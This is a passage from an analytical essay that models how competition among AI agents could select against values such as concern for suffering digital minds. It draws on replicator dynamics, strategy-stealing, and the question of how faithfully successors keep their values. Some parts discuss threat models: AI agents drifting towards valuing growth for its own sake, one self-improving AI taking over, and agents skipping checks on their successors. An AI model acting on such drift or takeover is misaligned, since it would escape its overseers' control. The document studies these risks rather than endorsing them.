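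Advocates might lose power well before competition selects for particular values. Boycotts, strikes and votes work because companies and governments depend on the people who take part, and campaigns for animals have used the same kinds of pressure. If that dependence ended, most humans could care about animals as much as before and still be unable to do much for them.

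## How quickly selection would erase an advocated value

In the economy of AI workers, the agents who care about suffering programs start with a 10% share and lose just under 0.1 percentage points of it in the first year. The yearly loss shrinks along with the share, so they would still hold more than 3% after a little over a century, by which time a constant loss would have left them with nothing. Nobody has measured how much any moral value slows AI agents' growth, so all the rates in the worked examples are illustrative.

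### The replicator equation

The usual tool for this calculation is the replicator equation. In words, a group's share changes at a rate equal to the share itself times the gap between the group's growth rate and the average growth rate. In symbols:

dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

Here x is the group's share of the total, f is its growth rate, f̄ is the average growth rate of all groups weighted by their shares, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes.

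Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, call this the most widely used equation in evolutionary game theory. That field studies how strategies spread when the success of each depends on how common the others are. The statistician Ronald Fisher had earlier proposed the same form for types with constant growth rates. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives the equation for two kinds of trader from the growth of their "population masses (or capital)", so x can be a share of wealth as well as a share of the population.

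With only two groups, the equation becomes much simpler. Let the holders of a value grow more slowly than everyone else by s per year. The average growth rate then lies above the holders' rate by s × (1 − x), which gives:

dx/dt = −s × x × (1 − x)

The loss is fastest when the holders have half of everything, and slow when they have very little or nearly all.

It is easier to see what happens over long periods by using odds, meaning the holders' share divided by everyone else's. If the holders start with resources P and grow at rate a, they have P × e^(at) after t years. The others start with Q, grow at rate b, and have Q × e^(bt). Dividing one by the other gives:

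odds after t years = starting odds × e^(−st), where s = b − a

So the odds shrink by the same proportion every year, whatever the starting point. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses this derivation to predict which of two cell lines will crowd out the other. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* applies the same rule to coronavirus variants. A variant with an advantage of 0.1 per day goes from 10% of cases to 90% in 44 days. A moral value with a disadvantage of 1% a year takes about 440 years to fall from 90% to 10%.

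### A disadvantage of 1% a year

The concerned agents start with 10% of resources, so their odds are 1 to 9. With s at 1% a year, their share is about 3.9% after 100 years and 0.07% after 500. (This treats growth as continuous. If growth of 4% and 5% compounds once a year, s is about 0.96%, which makes little difference.)

Now suppose a campaign doubles their share from 10% to 20% before the competition begins. This improves their odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Selection takes ln(2.25)/0.01, or about 81 years, to return the concerned agents to 10%, after which their share follows the same path to zero as it would have without the campaign.

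The delay depends heavily on s:

| Disadvantage per year | 10% share after 100 years | 10% share after 500 years | Delay from starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.9% | 9.6% | about 8,100 years |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 6.3% | about 810 years |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.07% | about 81 years |
| 10% | 0.0005% | practically zero | about 8 years |

Much bigger campaigns don't gain proportionally more time. At 1% a year, raising the share from 10% to 50% delays the decline by about 220 years, and raising it to 99% delays it by about 680. If we add up the extra share from doubling 10% to 20% over all future time, counting every year equally, the gain is equivalent to holding the whole economy for about 12 years. If values were frozen instead, the extra 10 percentage points would add up to that much after 118 years and continue to accumulate.

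A fast-growing economy probably makes s larger. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticises biologists for reporting the ratio of two growth rates when the speed of selection depends on the difference between them. Growth rates of 4% and 5% have the same ratio as 40% and 50%, but the second difference is ten times as large. If concern for digital minds always reduces its holders' growth by a fifth, selection would undo the doubling in about 8 years in an economy growing by 50% a year.

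These figures are all shares, and as Bostrom noted, the losers of such a competition needn't shrink in absolute terms. After 100 years of growth at 4%, the concerned agents' 10 units have become about 546, while everyone else has more than 13,000. The concerned agents may therefore be able to do more for digital minds over time, at least until growth stops.

### Equal growth and imperfect copying

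If s is zero, the odds stay constant apart from random drift, so a campaign that doubles the share doubles it permanently. This could happen if, for example, altruists reinvested as much as everyone else and put off spending on their values.

The calculation so far also assumes perfect copying. Suppose instead that a fraction m of the indifferent agents turn into concerned ones every year, through errors in copying, through retraining or because somebody persuades them. Then:

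dx/dt = −s × x × (1 − x) + m × (1 − x) = (1 − x) × (m − s × x)

The share stops changing when s × x equals m, so it settles at m/s. With s at 1% and one conversion per thousand indifferent agents a year, that is 10%, as in the example with the Price equation. A group starting at 20% falls to about 14.4% after 100 years and 10.1% after 500, while a group starting at 1% climbs to 6.5% and then 9.9%. The early campaign leaves almost no trace, and yet the value survives. Biologists call this a balance between mutation and selection, and it explains why some harmful genes never quite disappear. (If m is larger than s, conversion outpaces selection and the value takes over.)

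Here, a permanent increase in m would change the final share, but a higher starting share would not. Doubling m from 0.1% to 0.2% a year would double the final share to 20%.

Copying errors can also make concerned agents lose their concern. If this happened to 1% of them each year, the share in this example would settle at about 4.9% instead of 10%. Errors in both directions erase a head start even when s is zero, because the share settles where gains and losses cancel. Equal growth therefore preserves the effect of early advocacy only if agents copy their values accurately.

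### Values that pay only when they are common

Some values might slow the growth of a small minority that holds them but speed the growth of a large one. Suppose the concerned agents refuse to trade with anyone who runs suffering programs. If only a few agents take part, they mostly lose business themselves, but if many do, the agents they boycott lose more. Let the concerned agents' annual growth advantage be 0.05 × (x − 0.3), where x is their share of resources, so that they break even at 30%. At a share of 10% they have a disadvantage of 1% a year, as in the running example, and at 40% they have an advantage of 0.5% a year.

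Now the starting share determines the outcome. A group that starts at 25% falls to 10% in about 190 years and to 1% in about 375. A group that starts at 35% reaches 90% in about 230 years and 99% in about 300. Tarnita and Traulsen describe the same pattern in coordination games such as the Stag Hunt, in which hunters benefit from cooperating only if enough others do too.

A campaign that falls short of the threshold only delays the value's disappearance. In this example, moving from 10% to 20% delays it by about 109 years, somewhat longer than before because the disadvantage is milder near the threshold. But if one in a thousand indifferent agents starts to care each year, a low share settles at 10% instead of falling to zero, and the threshold drops from 30% to 20%. The same campaign would then bring the group right to the threshold. If conversion is slightly higher, above about 0.11% a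 year, the threshold disappears and the value spreads from any starting share.

Thresholds only help advocates if a value becomes more advantageous as it becomes more common. A value can also be most advantageous when it is rare. For instance, a few customers might want computing that they know involves no suffering, and a few suppliers might be enough to serve them all. The value's share would then settle at the break-even point whether it started above or below it, and early advocacy would have no lasting effect. It is hard to predict whether concern for digital minds would do better when common or when rare. The boycott case, at least, needs agents who can check what others are running and who won't cheat, and neither is guaranteed.

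### Longtermists, shorttermists and fanatics

*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) applied the replicator equation to human values. The paper came from a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing future suffering. It responds to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that the people who care most about the long-term future will have the most influence over it, and that their values are not much worse than his own. Crawford calls people who care about the long-term future and roughly share Christiano's values "aligned longtermists", and people who don't care much about it "shorttermists".

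In the simplest version of the model, aligned longtermists start as 1% of the population and spread 10% faster than shorttermists. Spreading includes both persuasion and having children, and a time step can be a year or a decade. Crawford proves from the equation that if the advantage never ends, aligned longtermists eventually make up nearly the whole population.

Crawford mistakenly says they reach 5% after 7 steps. Their odds have to rise from 1/99 to 5/95, a factor of about 5.2, which takes ln(5.2)/0.1, or about 16.5 steps, if growth is continuous and just over 17 if it compounds once per step. After 7 steps they would have only about 2%, and reaching 5% that soon would require an advantage of about 24%. Crawford's figures for a 50% advantage, about a tenth of the population after 5 steps and 60% after 10, are roughly right. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument about who wins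 in the end, but it matters for estimating how fast a movement could grow.

Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the long-term future but want something terrible, as Nazis and Maoists did. They start at 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for aligned longtermists and 1 for shorttermists. Over about eight steps, the aligned group's share rises from 1% to just over 20%. By then the fanatics have about half the population, and the aligned share begins to fall. According to the equation, it is back to little more than 1% by step 20.

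The delay result holds for any two groups within a larger population, because the ratio between them changes only with the difference in their growth rates. If the aligned longtermists had started at 2%, the fanatics would have overtaken them about 2.3 steps later. The example also shows that a value's recent growth can be a poor guide to its prospects. The aligned group outgrew the shorttermists throughout but lost to the fanatics, whom hardly anyone would have noticed at the start.

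Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to stay ahead permanently, but finds it just as implausible that aligned longtermists would permanently outgrow every such group. An appendix gives a case in which the longtermists win even though some fanatical group is always growing faster. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% each and take turns growing at a rate of 2, while the other nine grow at 0.8. Aligned longtermists start with 5% and grow at a steady 1.5. Each fanatical group averages only 0.92 over a full cycle, so the longtermists overtake them all.

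### Changing conditions, persuasion and limits to growth

The appendix also shows that if s varies over time, the change in the odds depends on its total. If concern is selected against at 1% a year for a century and then favored at 1% a year for the next, its share ends where it began, unless the group became so small in the first century that chance wiped it out. But no one knows how s would vary. Crawford calls the rate at which a group's influence spreads "highly intractable to estimate", and this applies at least as much to AI agents as to people.

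Selection also acts on combinations of values, so the relevant s is the one for the whole combination. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models investors who are wrong about how fast the economy grows. If investors are otherwise alike, the mistaken ones eventually lose everything, although in realistic calibrations the process is "excessively slow". But if investors also differ slightly in patience or in their attitude to risk, a mistaken investor can end up dominating the market. By analogy, agents who care about digital minds might gain share because they are also unusually patient, even though the concern itself puts them at a disadvantage.

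Persuasion can easily outpace selection over a few decades. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, found that Americans from larger families are more likely to oppose same-sex marriage. Between 2004 and 2018 an average of 41% of adults opposed it, and Vogl and Freese estimate that the figure would have been 38% if family size had been unrelated to people's views. By that estimate, differences in family size raised the odds of opposition by about 13% over one generation, or roughly 0.4% a year if a generation lasts 30 years. Over the same 14 years, opposition fell from 58% to 25%, so the odds fell by about 10% a year. Whatever changed people's views worked more than twenty times as fast as differences in family size.

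Selection has had a more visible effect on attitudes worldwide. Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, used surveys from 78 countries to score support for gender equality in work, education and politics on a 100-point scale. Between 1995 and 2022, the average country's score rose from 52.1 to 62.5, but the average adult's rose only from 52.7 to 55.2, partly because the populations of less egalitarian countries grew faster. If each country had kept its 1995 share of the world's adults, the average adult would have scored 57.0, making the increase about 72% larger. These are correlations, and egalitarian views may not themselves slow population growth. Still, the comparison shows that support for a value can grow in most countries while barely increasing across the world's population.

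One can add persuasion to the model as a conversion rate like m, but a constant rate is crude because arguments spread faster when more people make them and sometimes stop working. AI agents might also change their minds far more or far less readily than people do. If they couldn't be persuaded at all, the American figures would be a poor guide, and even a small s would eventually determine which values prevail.

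A further assumption is that growth never meets a limit. Chevin simulated two strains of an organism that grow by 8% and 9% a generation. In one version, both strains have the same maximum population. As the total population approaches that maximum, the difference in growth disappears and the strains' shares stop changing. Something similar could happen to AI workers. Suppose the economy can grow from 100 units to at most 100,000, and both groups slow down in the same proportion as it fills up. Concerned agents who start with a 10% share then end up with about 2.7% permanently, and those who start with 20% end up with about 5.7%. Early advocacy has a lasting effect in this case, even though concern is a disadvantage throughout.

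This works only if concern slows growth without making it harder to keep what one already has. Settlers who own a star system might meet that condition, but a copied worker who earns barely enough to rent its hardware does not. Tarnita and Traulsen caution more generally that in limited populations, an equation that tracks only each type's share can't predict the outcome when types differ both in how fast they grow on their own and in how they affect one another. A type that seems certain to disappear may survive.

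The agents in these models also never look ahead. At a disadvantage of 1% a year, the concerned agents have about 75 years before their share falls from 10% to 5%. Real agents could foresee this decline and use the time to cut their spending or trade support for a binding rule. Crawford suggests that the model could help a group decide when, if ever, to lock in its values, by showing what to expect if it doesn't. In the example with fanatics, the aligned longtermists would do best to seek a deal by about the eighth step, while they still have a fifth of the population. But the fanatics could do the same calculation and would have good reason to wait.

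## Can altruistic agents compete on equal terms?

An agent that can look ahead can avoid a slow decline by delaying its altruistic spending. In the economy of AI workers, the concerned agents lose ground because they give up a fifth of their growth to protect programs that may suffer. They could instead spend nothing for now, grow at 5% like everyone else, and spend on protecting digital minds once doing so no longer weakens their position. Their share would stay at 10% for as long as they waited. If agents with good values can always do something like this, final values would stop affecting growth, and one premise of the selection argument would fail.

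Paul Christiano, whose optimism about the future prompted Crawford's model of fanatics, named this idea "strategy-stealing". The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy, so their values put them at no built-in disadvantage. They may still lose through bad luck or a poor start.

### Racing first and spending later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that altruistic agents can compete even in the race to settle space, the setting where Hanson's argument is strongest. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as they can. In Hanson's model, a colony that keeps resources for its members' welfare falls behind the front. Shulman's answer is that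 the Eudaimonians' probes can race exactly as the Locusts' do, with instructions to turn to welfare once the front has moved on.

An instruction about what to do at the end would add almost nothing to the mass of a self-copying probe. The probe already has to carry an AI, star charts and a library of technology, so the instruction might add one part in a billion to its data. Data would make up little of the probe's mass, so Shulman guesses that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians, who carry the instruction, would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite strikes and uneven distances between stars would affect their progress far more.

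Even a disadvantage that small would decide the outcome if the race went on forever, but the race ends because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. The Eudaimonians can therefore also tell when to stop burning resources for extra speed. The extra speed gains them less as fewer unclaimed galaxies remain, and nothing once they reach the last ones.

Hanson accepted the logic, provided the patient settlers control a large fraction of the initial frontier, but remarked that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The plan also requires that settlers can defend what they hold. If attackers usually win, a civilisation that turns its resources to welfare becomes a target and would have to keep arming itself indefinitely.

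Competition among AI workers in a market has no obvious end. If it never ends, and the concerned agents must reinvest everything for as long as it lasts, they never help a single program. They might do better to spend very little than to spend nothing, since even a millionth of a very large economy could pay for a good deal. If they gave up a millionth of their growth instead of a fifth, their disadvantage would be 0.000005% a year, and selection would take about 16 million years to undo a doubling of their share from 10% to 20%.

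### Why animals and charities did not wait

Christiano made the general argument in 2013, and *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes and replies to it. Christiano argued that evolution doesn't favour selfishness as such. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first agent would put off making people happy and gather resources too, or join with others to stop the second from spreading, so that it kept a share it could use later.

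History seems to suggest that altruistic agents can't compete on equal terms, since animals that look after themselves and their young have clearly done better than animals that look after strangers. Christiano's explanation is that animals act on drives, such as hunger and fear, that respond to what is near, rather than working backwards from a distant goal. An animal that happened to care about strangers would have helped them straight away, to its own disadvantage, and left fewer descendants. To produce animals that spread, evolution had to give them drives that led them to do so.

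Human organisations have a similar problem. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand readily, but those that value something else find it hard to expand merely as a means without compromising their purpose.

People also pass on their values badly. A foundation meant to last for generations, for instance, has to hire its staff from the general population, whose values gradually become the foundation's own. Even someone who was both patient and altruistic had no reliable way of producing successors who were. AI systems might overcome both obstacles, if they can plan over long periods and decide what their successors will value. (How accurately they could copy values is a separate matter.)

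Christiano concluded, in a passage Tomasik quotes, that "What natural selection selects for is patience." Patient investors earn more and end up with more of the wealth. People who care about politics a century from now will use their influence to shape the politics of that time, while others try to win this year's political fight. Over a long enough time, preferences about one's own near future should lose influence to preferences about the world in the very long run.

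This could happen too late to help. The first AI systems to run much of the economy may be about as short-sighted as people, and until patient systems replace them, selection would act directly on what they want. An AI that cared about programs that suffer and acted on that concern immediately would lose out, as the altruistic animal did. The fewer generations it takes for AI systems to become patient, the more of their original concern will remain.

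### Patient rivals

Tomasik accepts that far-sighted altruists may hold on to some power, but doubts that they would gain much. Corporations, armies and rich people are already strategic, and he can't see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone take influence from them. Getting into AI early doesn't favour altruists in particular, because wealthy egoists will invest in AI companies too. Anyone who expects to live for billions of years also has selfish reasons to be just as patient as an altruist. Tomasik's default guess is that the balance between egoists and altruists in the far future will be roughly what it is among today's elites, with altruism in the minority.

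He also expects much of today's altruism to disappear, because it comes from emotions that evolved as by-products and that prompt people to help now. Cooperation between powerful agents should do well, since both sides gain from it. Animals and suffering programs give nothing back to those who help them, so compassion for them might survive only in agents who deliberately protect their ability to act on it later.

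In Crawford's account, fanatics can be just as patient as altruists and may be better at seizing power. Careful altruists have reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because they take the stakes seriously, know how little they can predict, and suspect that some of their own values would not survive further thought. Fanatics have few such doubts, and the same is true of politicians who reshape institutions for short-term advantage and change the distant future by accident. Crawford allows that altruists may reason better and find allies more easily, and doesn't claim to know which side comes out ahead.

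These replies count against Christiano's optimism more than against strategy-stealing. If patient egoists, patient fanatics and patient altruists all grow at the same rate, selection removes the impatient and leaves the rest in the same proportions relative to one another. Hesitation does count against strategy-stealing, because an altruist who adopts a fanatic's plan a century late isn't following the same strategy.

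A minority also has less protection than a majority. Suppose all resources are divided into ten equal lots, the amount to be won is fixed, and the rules treat every lot alike. If agents with good values hold nine lots, they can manage each one exactly as the owner of the tenth does. By symmetry, the expected winnings from each lot are then a tenth of the total, so these agents can expect nine-tenths. But the concerned agents in the worker economy have only one lot. They can match any rival while the owners of the other nine lots act separately, but copying a single rival won't help if those owners combine against them.

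*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a short commentary on Christiano's list of eleven possible failures, adds that Jessica Taylor's formal argument for the assumption requires a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is always another's loss. Real contests aren't zero-sum, because both sides can lose. An agent that doesn't mind destruction can gain by threatening one that does.

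According to the same commentary, people can more easily build AIs and institutions to pursue goals that are easy to check. This is bad for digital minds, because an owner can check an account for profit, but nobody knows how to tell whether a program is suffering. An agent that delegates its growth to others can therefore pursue money much more easily than money made without suffering.

### Locusts

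In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supposes that engineers have learned to make AI systems pursue whatever goals their owners choose, and asks whether good values could still lose. He is sure that biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive as workers, but their values could compete if capable AIs worked on their behalf.

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two ways in which competition might spoil this. In one, competition leaves everyone worse off by their own standards. Two countries that fear each other build large arsenals, though both would rather have small ones and spend the money elsewhere. Settlers who burn star systems to arrive slightly sooner are in the same position if all of them would prefer to go slower. The agreement they need may be hard to reach, but everyone wants it. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination could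 avoid many of these losses.

Competition can also put good values at a disadvantage without harming everybody. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, and a utilitarian both want resources left at the end, one to make paperclips and the other to create happiness. Either can copy the other's strategy until that last step, and both would gain from a treaty against waste. Carlsmith's "locusts", however, value growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust burns each galaxy it reaches as fast as possible, which might get it to the next one 1% faster. It has no reason to accept a treaty against waste, because it values the burning itself.

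Shulman's example also uses locusts, but his Locusts gained only a hundredth of a light-year over 10 billion light-years. A 1% speed advantage would gain 100 million light-years over the same distance, enough to reach a great many galaxies first. The Eudaimonians could burn galaxies to keep up, and Shulman expects they would do some of this at first, but they can't fill a burned galaxy with happy people. If keeping pace meant burning nearly everything, they could copy the locusts perfectly and still have almost nothing left to do good with.

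Nobody has worked out the physics and engineering that determine whether burning a galaxy would increase speed by 1% or by no measurable amount. If probes soon reach a maximum speed, and defenders can hold what they settle, locusts gain little. In a comment on Carlsmith's transcript, one reader put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, so that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. If attackers did have the advantage, good agents would have to build weapons to match, and locusts would not mind an arms race.

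Carlsmith admits that the example is a bit of a cheat, because he can search all possible values for the one that beats his own. Actual competition may never produce a pure locust. His worry is more plausible if the change is gradual. Agents that start to value power or growth for their own sake, even a little, may gain a small advantage each time, so selection could push towards locusts even if nobody designs one.

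*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, extends this to argue that selection is not neutral between values. (The title refers to the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal.) An AI that gathers resources in order to make paperclips one day has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more capable but less devoted to paperclips. An AI that values intelligence and keeping its options open for their own sake has neither problem, and it might pull ahead over many rounds of self-improvement.

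The natural defence is that the paperclip maker can do science and collect computing power "for now", as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. The essay's answer is that selection continually favours agents whose motives hold together as their understanding changes, so following the right plan once isn't enough. That is a fair point about durability, but the essay doesn't estimate how large a competitive disadvantage this creates. If the disadvantage is anything like Shulman's one part in a trillion, it could never matter. It is probably larger for agents that care about suffering than for paperclip makers, because they would have to decide whether each new kind of program can suffer.

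### Scruples and other handicaps

Locusts are the hardest case for strategy-stealing, but Carlsmith also lists some more ordinary cases. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal even when their rivals are willing to. They may have to protect frail biological humans, which gives an enemy something to attack. They may use resources to ensure that their successors share their values, while a rival is content with whatever its "mind children" want. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others.

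Caution can be a competitive disadvantage even among agents who would endorse it on reflection. An agent that never asks whether its strategy causes suffering saves the time a more thoughtful competitor spends on the question, and may win with a strategy that it would have found horrifying if it had looked into it. The disadvantage would be especially large in a race to launch space probes.

The most competitive methods may themselves be bad. Carlsmith points out that the common reassurance that free societies have outperformed dictatorships rests on about a hundred years of history and a small sample of the possible arrangements. Some form of tyranny or exploitation that nobody has tried might do better than free societies, particularly once economies no longer depend on human workers.

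Scruples can help an agent compete as well as hinder it, because an agent known to keep its word can make deals that a known cheat can't. Carlsmith himself doubts that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness. He gives the example of a shark, which would beat a gorilla in the water but lose to it on land.

### The cost of minding suffering

Shulman's argument works best for values about how to use resources in the end. Someone who minds suffering also has to care about how they get the resources. The researcher Jim Buhler builds on this difference by comparing two groups that both want to fill space with happy lives, but only one of which also minds suffering. Suppose that expanding at full speed would cause one unit of suffering for every ten units of happiness. The group that minds suffering has reason to slow down, look for gentler methods and perhaps leave some places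 unsettled, while the other has no reason to do any of this. Buhler calls the ratio a "disvalue penalty", which here is one to ten for the group that minds suffering and zero for the other.

The first group has to take some precautions before or during its expansion. This weakens a reply he considers, that the group could expand now and worry about suffering later. A group that wants to avoid a terrible war has to prepare before it meets its rivals. If the programs that run its expansion can suffer, they suffer during the expansion. The group also has more to lose if somebody corrupts its values or takes over its systems, so it has to invest in security early.

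Buhler adds that, today, the people who worry most about suffering also tend to doubt that settling space is a good idea. Selection against that doubt might therefore also remove concern about suffering. People who have this concern could try joining the indifferent group and arguing for caution from the inside, but the more they slow settlement down, the more likely the group is to push them out.

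Buhler is very unsure how strong the effect is. He is largely convinced by Shulman's reasons for expecting selection against wanting happy lives to be weak, and he claims only that selection against minding suffering would be stronger. That seems right, and it matters a great deal for digital minds, since advocates mostly want people not to run programs that suffer.

### Workers who produce more when they suffer

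Suppose AI workers learn faster if mistakes cause them something like pain. Nobody knows whether they do, though Tomasik thinks suffering seems to be an important part of rapid learning. Say 100 units of resources earn 5.5 units a year with suffering workers and 5 with comfortable ones. The concerned agents own 10 units and everyone else owns 90. Both groups reinvest everything they earn.

If the concerned agents refuse to use suffering workers, they grow at 5% a year and the others at 5.5%. Over 200 years, their share falls from 10% to about 4.1%. They cause no suffering themselves, but they don't prevent any either, because the others run as many suffering workers as they would have anyway.

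The concerned agents could instead pay the others to treat their workers well. An owner who switches to comfortable workers loses half a unit a year on every 100, so compensating all of them costs 0.45 units in the first year. The concerned agents earn 0.5 units, so they can pay this, and all the suffering stops. But they have almost nothing left to reinvest, while the others, with their compensation, keep growing at 5.5%. By the fourth year the concerned agents can no longer afford to pay everyone.

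Strategy-stealing here means that the concerned agents run suffering workers themselves. Suppose they do so for 200 years, after which growth stops for everyone but resources keep earning the same returns. The concerned agents still have 10% of the economy. They can now make their own workers comfortable and pay every other owner to do the same for as long as the economy lasts. If they had refused from the start to use suffering workers, they could have paid to make only about 43% of the others' workers comfortable.

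The altruistic agents' own workers have suffered for two centuries to make this possible, but in a growing economy most of that suffering happens near the end of the period, when there are the most workers. Measured in resources multiplied by years, the extra suffering the agents can now prevent will exceed all the suffering they caused after about three and a half years of prevention.

On these numbers, an agent who only wants to minimize suffering should copy the indifferent owners. But the calculation relies on three assumptions that favor this plan: growth stops on a known date, agents who have profited from suffering for 200 years still want to end it, and owners don't create extra suffering workers to demand larger payments. If any of these assumptions fails, concerned agents who gave up their restraint may have made things worse.

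Some agents would still refuse because they think it wrong to cause suffering even to prevent more of it, and their share would keep falling. Selection could therefore remove the rule against causing suffering while leaving the wish to reduce it. In that case, years spent teaching people the rule would have little lasting effect.

Low wages make refusal even harder. The copied accountant needed $4,000 of hardware a year, and competition drove its wage down to $4,200. If suffering copies do 10% more work and competition drives their wage down to the same $4,200, a comfortable copy paid the same rate per piece of work earns about $3,820. That doesn't cover its hardware even in the first year, so somebody with other income would have to support it. If comfortable workers turned out to be more productive, even the indifferent owners would want them, and the problem would disappear.

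### What a head start would be worth

If strategy-stealing holds, the early distribution of long-term values persists, and so does any change that advocacy made to it. But advocates would have to consider how patient a value's holders are, as well as how many there are. Suppose agents who care about digital minds hold 10% of all resources and indifferent agents hold the other 90%. Patient agents hold 2 percentage points of the first share and 30 of the second. If all patient agents grow equally fast and the other agents' share shrinks to almost nothing, the share held by agents who care about digital minds falls from 10% to about 6% (2 out of 32).

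Winning over impatient agents who hold another 10% of resources would not increase that final share, unless they used their influence while they still had it. Winning over patient agents who hold 1% would raise it to about 9%. Persuading existing supporters who hold 1% to save and plan for the long run would do almost exactly as much good, and might be easier, since they already agree about the goal.

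Christiano himself thought spreading altruism was worthwhile but less urgent than keeping civilisation free of disruption, for two reasons. He guessed that the values left once short-term self-interest had faded would be perhaps ten times worse than his own, judged by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also thought altruists would produce most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of resources.

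His reasoning is reassuring for altruists who want to add good things to the world, because with 1% of a vast economy they can create a great many happy lives. It is much less reassuring about digital suffering. Patient altruists with 1% could look after their own programs perfectly, but the owners of the other 99% could still run whatever they liked. To protect the programs those owners run, altruists would have to pay the owners, persuade them, or get a rule that binds everyone. With such a rule, altruists would also not have to choose between falling behind and running suffering workers of their own.

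## Can AI systems pass on their values unchanged?

An agent that races first and spends later has to want the same thing at the end as at the start. The concerned agents who ran suffering workers for 200 years, meaning to stop afterwards, needed each generation of AI systems to pass their concern on to the next. If a generation lasts a year and each handover has a 99.9% chance of preserving the concern, the concern has about an 82% chance of surviving all 200 handovers. If a generation lasts a week, there are about 10,400 handovers, and the chance falls to about 3 in 100,000.

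Successor fidelity is how closely an agent's successors share its values. Successors include both the agents it creates and the agent it later becomes, because an AI system that spends ten years learning on the job may end up with different values even if nobody replaces it.

### What perfect copying would stop

Selection can only act where agents' values differ. Some differences exist at the start, and others arise later, when copying goes wrong, training changes a system or someone changes their mind. Perfect copying would prevent only the later differences. Agents at a disadvantage would still lose ground, even if all their successors shared their values fully.

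If AI systems copied their values perfectly, though, competition could only select among values that somebody held at the start. Agents could not gradually come to like growth for its own sake, as Carlsmith worries they might, because each generation would have the same values as the last.

Perfect copying could also hurt a minority. In the earlier example, a steady supply of converts kept the concerned share at 10%. Perfect copying would stop these conversions, and the share would dwindle to nothing.

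### The case for faithful copies

Like MacAskill, Assadi expects that AI systems could keep their values far better than people do, because they need not age and their owners can copy them or reset them if their goals drift. Assadi adds that people pass information to the distant future mostly in writing, which can be destroyed by fire and doesn't fully capture what they meant. An AI system could use digital error correction to preserve its information and respond intelligently to threats to the computers that store it.

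Digital error correction makes a convincing case that AI systems can store their values unchanged. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a file, and each bit of each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. If the computer compares the copies every year and goes with the majority, a given bit ends up wrong only if it flips in at least two copies in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100,000 trillion.

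But this protects only the stored file. If a system's goals were stored separately from its knowledge of the world, it could learn and redesign itself without changing them. If goals and knowledge are mixed together, as they seem to be in today's language models, changing one may change the other. The system's owners can still restore it from the file, but they then lose what it has learned since. A firm that resets its AI accounting system every January has to compete with firms whose systems retain what they learned about last year's tax changes.

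### Agents that don't check their successors

An essay on whether competition will keep shaping values takes the opposite view. It argues that strategy-stealing works only if agents can ensure, without giving anything up, that their successors and later selves will still hold their values.

In practice, AI systems that want to pass on their values have to check whether their successors will share them, which takes time and resources. An agent that wants its successors to protect digital minds has to test whether a new design will do so, while a rival that is content with any powerful successor can skip that test and deploy the design sooner. Competition may therefore favour agents that care less about what their successors value.

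The same problem arises when an agent changes through experience. Some people give money away while they are young because they fear they will stop wanting to, and some religious people avoid learning things that might shake their faith. Both groups give up wealth or knowledge to protect their values. An agent that doesn't trust its copies may also hesitate to make many of them or send them far away.

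Selection also pushes towards fidelity, since agents that produce successors like themselves have more descendants like themselves. The author concludes that the level of fidelity selection favours depends on the circumstances and need not be the highest possible. The author speculates that this level is probably lower near unclaimed resources or new kinds of technology, where agents gain the most from a quick grab and new designs are hardest to check.

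The author calls agents "autopoietic", whatever their motives, if their actions on average increase the number and influence of similar agents in the future. A paperclip maximiser could be autopoietic, and so could an agent that follows strict moral rules, if the rules happen to make agents like it more powerful. The author remarks that the most effectively autopoietic agents will control the future, basically by definition. That is true, but it leaves open how closely their successors must resemble them.

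The author thinks there is at least a 30% chance that competition will continue to influence values indefinitely. The alternatives are that one self-improving AI takes over, or that an economy of AIs learns to create successors that share their makers' values perfectly. The author considers continuing competition at least about as likely as these. Both estimates are personal judgements made without any calculation.

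### Two AI firms

Suppose two AI firms start with equal resources. Each firm's yearly output is 20% of its resources, and it reinvests whatever it doesn't spend on verifying that new systems share its founders' values. The careless firm spends nothing on verification and grows at 20% a year. The careful firm spends 5% of its output on verification, so it grows at 19%.

Without any checks, 3% of a firm's resources pass each year to systems that want something else. Every 1% of output spent on checks halves this loss. The founders' values then fare as follows:

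| Output spent on checks | Growth of the whole firm | Yearly loss to other values | Growth of resources that still serve the founders' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 3.00% | 17.0% |
| 1% | 19.8% | 1.50% | 18.3% |
| 3% | 19.4% | 0.38% | 19.0% |
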